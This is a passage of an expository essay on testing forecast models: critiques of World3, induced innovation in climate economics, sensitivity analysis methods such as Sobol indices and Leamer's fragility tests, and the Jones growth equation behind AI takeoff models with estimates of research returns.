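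Nordhaus thought little had changed. He had to reconstruct the equations from a computer program the modellers supplied, because their publications did not describe them. He counted seven changes, among them higher soil erosion, lower resource use per unit of output, lower birth rates and the option to spend capital on pollution control. In the baseline run, food per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% in three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and falls to about 5% of its peak by 2100.

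His claim that both versions "rule out ongoing technological change" is fair to that baseline but too strong for the technology runs. His more useful contribution was a small model that reproduces the decline and shows what causes it. Without continuing technical progress, any one of four conditions is enough:

- a natural resource is essential, meaning that σ between it and other inputs is below 1;
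- land is essential for food in the same sense;
- population grows whenever incomes rise;
- pollution rises in fixed proportion to output and becomes catastrophic above some level.

Doubling the resources or the harvests, as the MIT team did in its tests, removes none of these conditions, and neither does a price system. Nordhaus wrote that prices can signal an absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it, a larger concession than economists had usually made in the 1970s.

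He then reversed the result with two changes, a Cobb-Douglas function and steady progress. He gave labour an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.2, and land and resources 0.1 each. With population growing at 1% a year and resource use falling by 0.5%, living standards rise if

h > 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra inputs don't explain, had risen by 1% to 2% a year in rich countries, four to eight times as fast as it needed to.

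That margin depends on the form of the equation. With Nordhaus's numbers but σ set at 0.5, if the other inputs together grow 2 percentage points a year faster than resource use, the resource's share of output rises from 10% to 50% in about 110 years and then approaches 100%. In the long run h has to exceed 1.5%, the middle of the historical range, so the result is very uncertain, whereas the same record of progress gives a comfortable result under Cobb-Douglas.

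Nordhaus himself drew a similar conclusion. He thought that theory cannot settle the question and that economists have to measure substitution, progress and population growth. So he estimated how much each kind of scarcity would slow world growth between 1980 and 2050, compared with a world where resources stayed abundant at current prices.

| Source of drag | Percentage points of growth a year |
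|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 0.029 |
| Entropy | 0 |
| Land | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
| Total | 0.31 |

Growth in output per person would fall from 1.6% a year to 1.29%, a noticeable loss but far from a collapse. Half of that drop comes from Nordhaus's own energy model. The climate figure is a compromise between rough guesses of the damage and of the cost of preventing it. He called all the numbers extremely tentative, and they leave out tropical deforestation, plagues and the loss of genetic diversity.

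Prices gave him firmer evidence about the past. The prices of coal and oil relative to wages fell by a factor of 5 to 6.5 between 1880 and 1970. Most minerals, and even American farmland, also became cheaper relative to wages. Standing timber was the exception. But the long decline mostly stopped around 1970, so extrapolating from the last 20 years would have produced a different forecast from extrapolating from the whole century.

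Martin Weitzman, one of two economists who commented on the paper, agreed with most of it but thought that spending on clean-up understates the cost of pollution. If extra spending improves the environment only weakly, the best response includes growing more slowly, and no accounts record that loss. He suggested that the true drag might be two or three times the spending. Applied to the local-pollution row, this would raise the total from 0.31 to between 0.35 and 0.40 points, so he was right that it would not reverse the conclusion. He expected roughly the same slowdown as Nordhaus but was less certain about it. He noted that economists had believed in limits to growth a century earlier and might change their minds again.

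Robert Stavins pointed out that gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should already have run out by the estimates in The Limits to Growth. World3 never relied on those estimates for single metals, so their failure is little evidence against the model. Stavins's more original point was that overshoot and collapse does happen to some living resources. Below a certain number, a species such as the blue whale can't breed fast enough to replace its losses. He wrote that whale stocks kept falling after the 1965 hunting ban. Unlike minerals, whales and many fisheries have no owners and no prices that rise with scarcity, so on this view who controls a resource can matter more than how much of it exists.

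### Lucas on estimated relations

Nordhaus recommended measuring the parameters, but the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one set of policies can change when the policies do, because people adjust their decisions to the new rules. Suppose households have only received one-off tax rebates, and an economist correctly estimates that they spend 20% of the money and save the rest. If the government then cuts taxes permanently, they may spend 90% of the extra money.

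Eoinaldo uses the term "Lucas critique" for forecasts that change the behaviour they predict, as when a warning about an epidemic keeps people at home. That is a real problem too, but Lucas's argument is about parameters that look constant when they actually depend on people's circumstances. It applies even if nobody hears the forecast.

The same argument extends naturally from a new policy to an unprecedented future. World3's curve for material use per person came from countries that grew rich while materials were cheap. If materials became very expensive, people would presumably use less at any given income. Estimates of σ from the same decades have the same problem. They may be too low, because most firms had little reason to look for substitutes, but they could also be too high, because firms may have made the easy substitutions first.

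Lucas wanted economists to model the tastes and technology behind decisions, and he expected both to stay the same when policy changed. This approach works reasonably well for a tax reform but helps less with a forecast for a century ahead, because technology also changes over that time.

### Induced innovation in climate models

In early climate-economy models such as DICE, which Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s, clean technology improves at a rate set outside the model. A carbon tax makes firms use less fossil fuel, but it does not speed up that improvement. Critics expected that including innovation induced by such taxes would make climate policy look much cheaper. Modellers added it in two main ways, by letting research spending respond to prices or by letting costs fall as production experience accumulates, which economists call learning by doing.

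Lawrence Goulder and Stephen Schneider took the first route in 1999. In their model, a carbon tax leads to more research on alternatives to fossil fuels, and this induced innovation makes a given cut in emissions cheaper. But researchers who move into clean energy leave other fields, where progress slows. Before counting environmental benefits, a given carbon tax can cost the economy more than it would without induced innovation, because firms cut emissions further. Induced innovation still raises the tax's net benefits, but by less than it would in a model where research is free.

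David Popp added energy research to DICE in 2004, using evidence on how energy prices affect patents. He found that ignoring induced innovation overstated the welfare cost of the best carbon tax by 8.3%. The effect on global temperature was small. Energy research's displacement of other research and firms' general underinvestment in research limited the gain most. How much endogenous technology changed the welfare cost, a central result, depended on a parameter for which there was little evidence.

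Daron Acemoglu and co-authors obtained a much larger effect in 2012. In their model, scientists choose between clean and dirty technology, and they prefer the field that is already more advanced and has the larger market. Without intervention, dirty technology keeps its lead and the economy heads for environmental disaster. If clean and dirty inputs are good enough substitutes, a temporary carbon tax and research subsidy can redirect scientists to clean technology, which then stays ahead without further intervention. With weaker substitutes, the government has to intervene permanently. If the inputs are complements, avoiding disaster requires ending long-run growth.

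Popp's result modestly corrects a cost estimate, while Acemoglu and co-authors' result changes which policy works. The difference comes largely from the form of the models. In DICE with Popp's additions, research has diminishing returns and the economy moves smoothly. In the 2012 model, an early lead reinforces itself, so a temporary policy can have permanent effects. Even in that model, σ between clean and dirty inputs determines the outcome, as σ between capital and oil did in 1974.

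### The under-forecasting of solar power

Most of these models forecast solar power poorly. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030, a level the world passed in 2016. Rupert Way and colleagues examined nearly 3,000 model projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while the actual rate was about 15%.

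Some of the models that failed treated technology as exogenous, but others included learning by doing. Way and colleagues also point to two restrictions that modellers had added by hand: minimum costs for solar power and limits on how fast it could spread. A learning equation has little effect in a model that stops deployment early, because learning depends on deployment.

The episode also does not prove that learning by doing caused the fall in costs. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year. An exogenous decline of 11% a year fits the same data equally well. The two explanations give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. If a doubling starts to take six years, the learning equation predicts that costs will fall by 36% over the next 12 years, while the exogenous trend predicts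 74%. Nordhaus later warned that confusing the two makes learning rates look higher than they are. This error matters a great deal to a government that hopes to bring costs down by subsidising production.

In this case, the whole profession assumed too little progress for more than a decade, even though good data were available every year. Economists have long worried about the opposite error, that modellers assume progress too freely. This case does not show that other technologies will progress as fast, and nuclear power became more expensive in several countries over the same decades.

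### World3 against later data

Later data appeared to support World3's defenders. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the 1972 runs with three decades of data and found that the standard run, which ends in collapse, fitted best. He reached a similar conclusion in 2014.

In her Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, Branderhorst (2020) repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of the model. She compared the levels and rates of change of ten variables with data available in 2019. She expected the standard run to fit best, but two other runs fitted better. One doubles the resources and ends in a pollution crisis, and the other adds many new technologies and ends in a moderate decline. The stabilized world run, which avoids decline, fitted worst. She later published a shortened version of the thesis under the name Gaya Herrington.

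All four runs fitted closely, which Branderhorst called a testament to World3's accuracy. But if a run with a collapse and a run without one both fit the data, the fit is no reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose a reader thinks a sharp decline and a moderate one are equally likely, and each had an 80% chance of producing the observed data. After seeing the data, the reader should still think them equally likely. Several variables diverge clearly between the runs only after 2020, and Branderhorst acknowledged that a few more years of data could reverse her ranking of the best fits.

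A good match before the turning point proves little. The original book, The Limits to Growth, projected 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, and eoinaldo gives the measured value as 370. The forecast was good, but anyone could have made it by extending the existing trend, without a theory of collapse.

In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and co-authors adjusted World3's parameters until the model fitted recent data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, though most variables peak higher and a few years later. This recalibration doesn't test the equations that produce the collapse, because the team kept those equations and tuned their parameters on data from years of growth. A version with continuing technical progress might fit the same years equally well.

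Model results for dates that have already passed are more informative. According to eoinaldo, the Sussex critics found that starting the world model in 1850 instead of 1900 made it collapse by 1970. The values for 1850 were guesses, however. In the baseline of Beyond the Limits, food per person fell from 1994 onwards, but in the real world it kept rising. If defenders reply that the MIT team never claimed to predict dates, they also weaken any claim that the model has been tracking reality.

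If the standard run's mechanism is right, the share of capital tied up in extraction should rise well before output peaks. Nordhaus's figures for the United States showed little sign of such a rise. Mining made up less than 3% of output in 1979. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour rose by 6% a year in copper mining and 3.4% in coal mining, compared with 0.7% in nonfarm business, but fell by 3.5% a year in oil and gas. These figures cover one country that imports many of its materials, and labour productivity is a poor guide to industries that use so much capital. Up-to-date figures of the same kind for the whole world would test the standard run better than another comparison of population curves.

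## How sensitivity analysis tests a model's assumptions

In sensitivity analysis, a modeller changes an assumption, runs the model again and sees how much the result changes, without waiting decades for such data. World3 was an early test case for the method.

### Ten per cent changes to World3

The MIT team had tested World3 by changing parameters by hand and inspecting the graphs. In *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) tested it more systematically. They changed each parameter by a small percentage, compared the effects on the main variables, and then changed the most influential parameters together. In *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) quote Vermeulen and De Jongh's best-known result, that changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975 averted the model's population collapse.

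All three parameters concern industry: the capital-output ratio (the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year), the average lifetime of industrial capital, and the share of industrial output that goes to consumption. Vermeulen and De Jongh raised the ratio and the consumption share while shortening the lifetime, and also tried the reverse. In further runs they added 10% changes to desired family size and to the length of people's reproductive lives.

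A rough calculation shows why such small changes matter. Wolfram, a software company with its own version of World3, lists a capital-output ratio of 3 and a consumption share of 43%. The other inputs are assumptions: capital lasts 14 years, mining uses 5% of it, and farming and services take 22% of industrial output. That leaves 35% of industrial output for investment.

| Change of 10% | Growth of industrial capital per year |
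|---|---|
| None | 3.9% |
| Higher capital-output ratio | 2.9% |
| Higher consumption share | 2.6% |
| Shorter lifetime of capital | 3.1% |
| All three | 0.9% |
| All three in the opposite direction | 7.3% |

Capital grows by the difference between investment (about 11 units a year for every 100 units of capital) and wear (about 7), so modest changes to either can eliminate most of the growth. With all three changes, capital takes 77 years to double instead of 18. This is presumably the combination that averted the collapse, though it may only have delayed the collapse until after 2100, when the model stops. In *Investigations into the World3 Model*, Thissen (1978) found that the growth and decline of capital and resources drive growth and decline in the rest of the model, which helps explain why industrial parameters have so much influence.

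Turner (2008) notes that the modellers had run detailed sensitivity tests. Their usual defence, that only "broad behavior modes" matter, fails here because collapse and no collapse are different modes. Donella Meadows was more forthcoming in a passage from *Groping in the dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), which the online encyclopedia EncycloReader reproduces. She was relatively confident in the feedback loops but called some of the parameters "pure guesses". She also found some structural assumptions both dubious and influential, including the constant capital-output ratio and the treatment of investment as whatever output is left over. The consumption share matters so much in the table because, under the second assumption, every extra unit consumed reduces investment by one unit.

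A better defence of World3 is that a change that takes effect in 1975 represents a change in society, not an error in measuring the past. If people consume more and industry almost stops expanding, the world has done roughly what *The Limits to Growth* recommended. But the test still shows how small a change would have been enough to avoid collapse in the model, which is hard to reconcile with the book's urgency.

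Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, think that early studies, particularly Vermeulen and De Jongh's, reached some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the parameters too generically. A uniform 10% change is crude, because 10% is a large error for a well-measured quantity but a small one for a guess. Still, Vermeulen and De Jongh seem to have picked the right parameters. When Du Plessix applied modern methods to World3 in *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (2021), the same three were the most influential in the capital sector. The lifetime of industrial capital was also among the parameters that Nebel and co-authors changed most in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023).

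### Changing one input at a time

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. With ten inputs, testing a high and a low value for each takes 21 runs, including the central one, while testing every combination of the three values would take 59,049. The method is also easy to explain, because each difference in the result has one obvious cause.

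Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several change together. In the table above, no single change brings growth below 2.6%, so a modeller who tried them separately might have called the growth robust. A careful modeller could still have estimated the combined result closely by adding up the three effects. Adding them up stops working when the effect of one input depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction.

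The extreme case is Y = X₁ × X₂, where the inputs are independent and both centred on zero. If either input is held at zero, Y stays at zero however much the other varies. A one-at-a-time analysis from the centre therefore detects no effect from either input, although together they determine Y completely.

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni made a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. If every input is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square, three a cube, and ten a ten-dimensional cube. Varying one input at a time from the centre reaches only points on the axes, at most 1 away from the centre, so all of them fit inside a sphere of radius 1. That sphere (a circle in two dimensions) fills 79% of the square and 52% of the cube, but only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube. Saltelli (2016)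 describes the remaining 99.75% as unexplored and calls the result a "state of total blindness".

That conclusion is slightly too strong. If Y is the sum of ten inputs, the 21 runs reveal everything about it, however much of the cube they miss. The argument shows how much of the cube a modeller hasn't explored, but how much that matters depends on the strength of the interactions between inputs. In a model full of feedback loops, nobody can assume in advance that those interactions are weak.

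### Changing everything at once

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together. The modeller gives each input a range and decides how likely each value in it is, then draws a value for each input according to those probabilities and runs the model. Repeating the draw and the run thousands of times produces a distribution of results instead of a single projection.

Heath and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis of World3 with a million runs. They calculated a parameter's uncertainty from the 1974 documentation where it contained enough data. Otherwise they based the standard deviation on the number of sources, using 15 to 20% for a parameter that rested on intuition or one source and 5 to 10% for the best supported. They admitted that these percentages were "essentially arbitrary".

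In Heath and colleagues' runs of World3, the standard deviation of world population reached about 1.5 billion, against a peak of about 7 billion in the standard run. But more than 95% of the runs produced curves of nearly the same shape. Few runs avoided a steep decline, though two of the 100 they plotted did. They concluded that World3's trends are stable even though its numbers are unreliable.

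This seems to contradict Vermeulen and De Jongh, partly because Heath and colleagues drew each parameter independently. If the three industrial parameters each have a standard deviation of 10%, one run in six moves a given parameter at least 10% in the direction that slows growth, but only one in 250 moves all three that far. If a common cause, such as a shift from steelworks to electronics, moved the three together, one run in six would move them all that far. The tests also differ because Heath and colleagues kept every parameter constant throughout a run, so none of their million runs includes a society that changes its behaviour in 1975 or at any other time. They suggest adding such changes, starting in a random year.

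The choice of range can matter even more. In the earlier example of a resource with a 250-year supply, the resource lasts forever if technology cuts the material needed per unit of output by more than about 4.4% a year. If a modeller draws that rate evenly from 0 to 4%, the resource lasts forever in none of the runs. With a range of 0 to 5%, it does so in 12% of runs, and with 2 to 6%, in 40%. All three ranges look reasonable, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much it depends on the range.

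### Sobol indices

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a result is. To find out which inputs cause the uncertainty, modellers often use the indices named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, which divide up the variance of the result. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, hold Xᵢ at one value, average Y over all the other inputs, and repeat this for every value of Xᵢ. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is the share that Xᵢ explains by itself. The total index also counts every interaction in which Xᵢ takes part:

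Sᵀᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. The total index for Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every other input exactly.

Let Y = X₁ × X₂, where each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Y is then also −1 or 1, with a variance of 1. Whether X₁ is −1 or 1, the average of Y is zero, because X₂ is as often negative as positive. Since this average doesn't vary with X₁, the first-order index of X₁ is 0. Knowing X₂ doesn't change the average of Y either, so the total index of X₁ is 1 − 0, or 1. By symmetry, X₂ has the same two indices. The total indices add up to 2 because each includes the full interaction.

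| Inputs in Y = X₁ × X₂ | First-order index of each | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Centred on 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Centred on 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.502 |

The equation is the same in every row, but in the last row the interaction has almost disappeared, and a one-at-a-time analysis would be adequate. A Sobol index therefore depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs as well as on the model, and poorly chosen ranges can make the index misleading. An input that stays the same in every run gets an index of zero, however important it is. The path of chip production in Kwa's AI timelines model would get a zero for this reason, because he fixed it in advance.

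Sobol indices also require many model runs. A common scheme needs 12,000 runs for ten inputs and a sample of 1,000. This is feasible for the small models of AI takeoff, one of which received such an analysis in October 2026. For larger models, the Morris method, which Du Plessix also used, is a first step that needs fewer runs. It changes one input at a time from many random starting points. In the product example, raising X₁ increases Y when X₂ is positive and reduces it when X₂ is negative. The average effect is about zero, but the average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, is not, so the method shows that X₁ matters. When an input's effect is uneven, the method doesn't show whether the cause is an interaction or a curved response to that input alone.

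### Leamer on fragile results

Economists had a similar argument about statistics. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that researchers fitted perhaps thousands of equations to the same data and published the one they liked. He proposed that they instead report which assumptions lead to which conclusions, and argued that nobody should believe a conclusion that a minor change in assumptions would reverse.

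Leamer's example was the death penalty. An ordinary regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 estimated that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which explanatory variables belonged in the equation. For each researcher, he calculated the lowest and highest estimates they could get by dropping or combining the variables they considered doubtful.

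| Researcher | What they are sure belongs in the equation | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|---|
| "Right winger" | Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| "Rational maximizer" | Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| "Eye-for-an-eye" | Probability of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| "Bleeding heart" | Economic conditions | −12.4 to 25.6 |
| "Crime of passion" | Economic and social conditions | −4.1 to 17.3 |

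The first two researchers could report that executions deter murder no matter which doubtful variables they left out. The other three could find that executions cause murders, depending on which ones they left out. Leamer concluded that the data could not support any claim about deterrence.

The discussion paper *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* objected that Leamer's method is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The objection has some merit, because somebody has to decide which variables are doubtful, and the extreme estimates may come from combinations of variables that no researcher would defend. But Leamer put those decisions in a table where readers can reject them. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later argued that he was right about the problem but not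 necessarily about the solution, and they preferred better research designs, such as natural experiments. That advice helps with estimating the effect of a law that some states have and others don't, but it helps less with a forecast for 2050, because there is no second world to compare with ours.

Leamer also distinguished sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, from the error caused by a wrong equation, which stays the same size. If a roomful of people measure the width of a coin with rulers, adding three more roomfuls halves the standard error but doesn't correct the rulers' limitations. The million runs of World3 have the same problem, because more runs show more exactly what the equations imply but give no further information about whether they are right.

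### The 2020 manifesto

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, turned such complaints into advice for modellers and the people who use their results. They first call on modellers to vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the mathematical relationships. Three of them had done this for forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate, and the estimates varied more than fivefold. By contrast, the modellers who projected 510,000 British deaths from an unchecked epidemic had varied one parameter and got a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Saltelli and colleagues also criticized a projection for Africa that raised ten uncertain probabilities by 10% each, as if all ten were equally uncertain, and the same objection applies to Vermeulen and De Jongh.

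They also warn against complexity. The US government's model of the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to cover a million years. They argue that the detail elsewhere was irrelevant because one key quantity, the time water needs to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Making an assumption endogenous carries the same risk. If nobody can estimate the new parameters well, the larger model can be more realistic but less certain.

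In the manifesto, Saltelli and colleagues also ask modellers to match a model to its purpose, avoid false precision and admit ignorance. The manifesto gives less guidance on how wide a range should be. A modeller who follows it may get a spread of results too wide to guide any decision, and Saltelli and colleagues accept this. They think experts should sometimes tell a politician that no number answers the question.

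### What no parameter test can show

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations and variables belong in a model. Varying the parameters doesn't capture it, because a mechanism that isn't in the equations has no parameter to vary. World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues think this omission alone nearly guarantees a collapse. All of their million runs lack that sector, so the stable trends they found are partly a product of the omission. They say such simplifications could cause larger errors than the parameters do.

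The form of an equation can have the same effect. Leamer describes a farmer who has tried one dose of fertilizer, compared it with none, and now wants the most profitable amount. If the farmer assumes the yield rises along a straight line, the best amount is either none or unlimited, depending on the price. Changing the slope can only switch the answer from one to the other. A curve through the same two points gives a moderate dose, but infinitely many curves fit, each with a different best dose. The farmer needs a third measurement, preferably at a high dose. Forecasters of AI takeoff can't easily get the equivalent, which would be data on research with hundreds of times today's labour.

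One partial remedy is to treat the model's structure as an input. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper by specialists in the field, counts alternative structures among the things an analysis can vary. A modeller could randomly assign each run either a Cobb-Douglas function or a CES function with a low elasticity of substitution, then calculate how much of the variance in the results comes from that choice. This is worth doing, but it requires a probability for each structure and covers only the structures somebody has thought of.

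Comparing models by different teams widens the range of ideas. Leamer showed that averaging two kinds of evidence halves the variance due to wrong equations if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 10%. Teams that read the same papers and use the same data probably make similar errors. Way and colleagues examined nearly 3,000 projections of solar costs from many models, and every projection was too pessimistic.

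Modellers can also fit a model to one period and test it on a later one. This works very well for weather, where forecasters have checked millions of predictions. It is harder for World3 and models of AI takeoff, which describe something that happens once, and mostly in the future. Heath and colleagues compared World3's standard run with data up to about 2017 and found that industrial output and food per person matched well, while population was about 11% higher than projected. Like the earlier comparisons, this one provides little evidence about the collapse.

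Leamer thought that the only way to find out whether a model is missing something important is to study where the data don't fit. In Heath and colleagues' comparison, the clearest misfit is in non-renewable resources, where far more is left than in the standard run, judging by fossil fuels. According to the model, the decline is therefore still to come. A critic could equally take the misfit as a sign that new technology keeps adding to the reserves, and further runs of the same equations won't show which interpretation is right.

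## The growth equation behind AI takeoff models

Most models of AI takeoff share one equation for progress, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in rich countries. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, identifies it in the AI Futures Project's model and those of the research group Forethought. The equation determines technological progress within the model instead of taking it as given. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on two exponents that nobody has measured well. It also depends on the assumption that constant exponents can describe progress.

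### How technology became endogenous

In Stiglitz's 1974 model of growth on a finite resource, technology improved at an exogenous rate. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer let researchers produce the improvement:

dA/dt = δ × L × A

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. If the number of researchers stays constant, technology grows by a constant percentage each year. Wages and profits determine how many people go into research, and therefore the growth rate.

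The equation also implies that doubling the research staff doubles the growth rate, which doesn't fit the historical record. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses data in which American research inputs grew by about 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or nearly thirtyfold in all. By Romer's equation, productivity growth should also have risen nearly thirtyfold, but it averaged 1.41% a year and showed no such rise.

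Jones, who had made this objection with earlier data, changed the exponents:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to work twice as fast, because many of them try the same things or wait for each other. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, so if β is 1, the research needed doubles each time. Romer's equation is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

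If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, technology growth slows toward zero. If the number of researchers grows at a rate of n a year, technology eventually grows at (λ/β) × n a year. Jones removed Romer's convenient exponent, but long-run growth in his model depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

In 1993, Michael Kremer made population endogenous in a model of the past million years. When food limits the population, more people produce more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Kremer found that the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. A quantity that grows this way follows dP/dt = kP² and would become infinite at a definite date. This feedback loop broke around 1900, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

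### AI as the research staff

AI could close the loop again, because a company can add AI workers without waiting for anyone to grow up. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency and C for a fixed stock of chips. If AI does all the research, and twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

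and k = δ × C^λ is a constant. The growth exponent p decides the shape of the curve. At p = 1 growth is exponential, below 1 it slows down in percentage terms, and above 1 it keeps accelerating.

This is because each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. When A doubles, the AI staff doubles too, so research goes 2^λ times as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research. Doublings therefore get faster only if λ is larger than β. Dividing both by β gives the usual test, that the returns to research, r = λ/β, must exceed 1. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

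Papers use different symbols for the exponent p. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as r, while Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, write it as 1 + φ. Ord's r is different from the r in the equation p − 1 = β × (r − 1). That second r crosses 1 when p does, but the same value of it can go with very different curves, depending on β. If it is 1.2, p is 1.2 when β is 1 and only 1.02 when β is 0.1.

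The substitution L = C × A also implicitly assumes that research needs chips only to run AI researchers. This is a strong assumption, because experiments need chips too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether labour can substitute for chips in experiments, and two versions of its model give opposite answers.

### Three curves with the same start

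Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at first at a rate of ln 3, about 1.1 a year, which would triple it every year if the rate stayed constant. After t years,

A = [1 + (1 − p) × 1.1 × t]^(1/(1−p))

for any p other than 1.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

When p is 1.2, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take about 4.6 years in total, at which point A becomes infinite.

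The highest curve is 6% above the lowest after six months and 28% above it after a year. According to Tadepalli, published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by a factor of ten, so a short record isn't enough to tell these curves apart. If growth follows the fast curve, most of it will have happened by the time the difference is obvious. The existing record is even less useful than a year of such data would be, because it comes from human researchers who got more chips every year.

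The threshold at 1 also matters less for the first few years than its prominence suggests. When p is 0.8, the feedback loop is dying out, but efficiency still rises 13-fold in three years. If automation immediately tripled the speed of research, the same rise would take one year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial speed-up as a separate parameter from r.

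### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works only if both have grown steadily for long enough to settle into a constant ratio. Erdil and colleagues compared this shortcut with estimates from statistical models in which progress is partly random.

| Field | Research input | Simple ratio | Fitted r |
|---|---|---|---|
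| US productivity, 1948–2014 | Research spending, adjusted for wages | 0.27 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) |
| Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | Tests of new versions | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
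| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and only the interval for the logic solvers lies entirely above 1.

The result for Stockfish depends heavily on the method. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4, which would imply an explosion. The fitted model, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, gives an r of 0.83 and a p of 0.92, which would imply a slowdown. The fitted value deserves more trust because progress in chess was very uneven, with a large jump when neural networks arrived in 2020.

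For each of the last four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single doubling time. They combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The doubling time narrowed that range a great deal, but the starting assumption still affects the estimates. This probably helps explain why the fitted value for linear programming is closer to 1 than the simple ratio is. Erdil and colleagues also warn that their choice of a typical speed of progress significantly affected the results.

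The American productivity data raise a more basic problem. Research input and productivity both rose so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that λ is zero, in which case research input has no effect and technology might as well be exogenous. The data on falling solar costs don't settle the question either. Few people believe research has no effect on technology, which is a good reason to keep the equation, but that reason doesn't come from the data. The Stockfish data did reject λ = 0, but volunteers may have run more tests when the program looked promising, in which case progress also increased research input.

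For language models, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made two estimates. When they counted published papers as the input, their central value of r came out above 1 and above those for vision and reinforcement learning. They then used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. Training had become about three times as efficient each year, while the company's compute grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, and using logarithmic growth rates, this works out as

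r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

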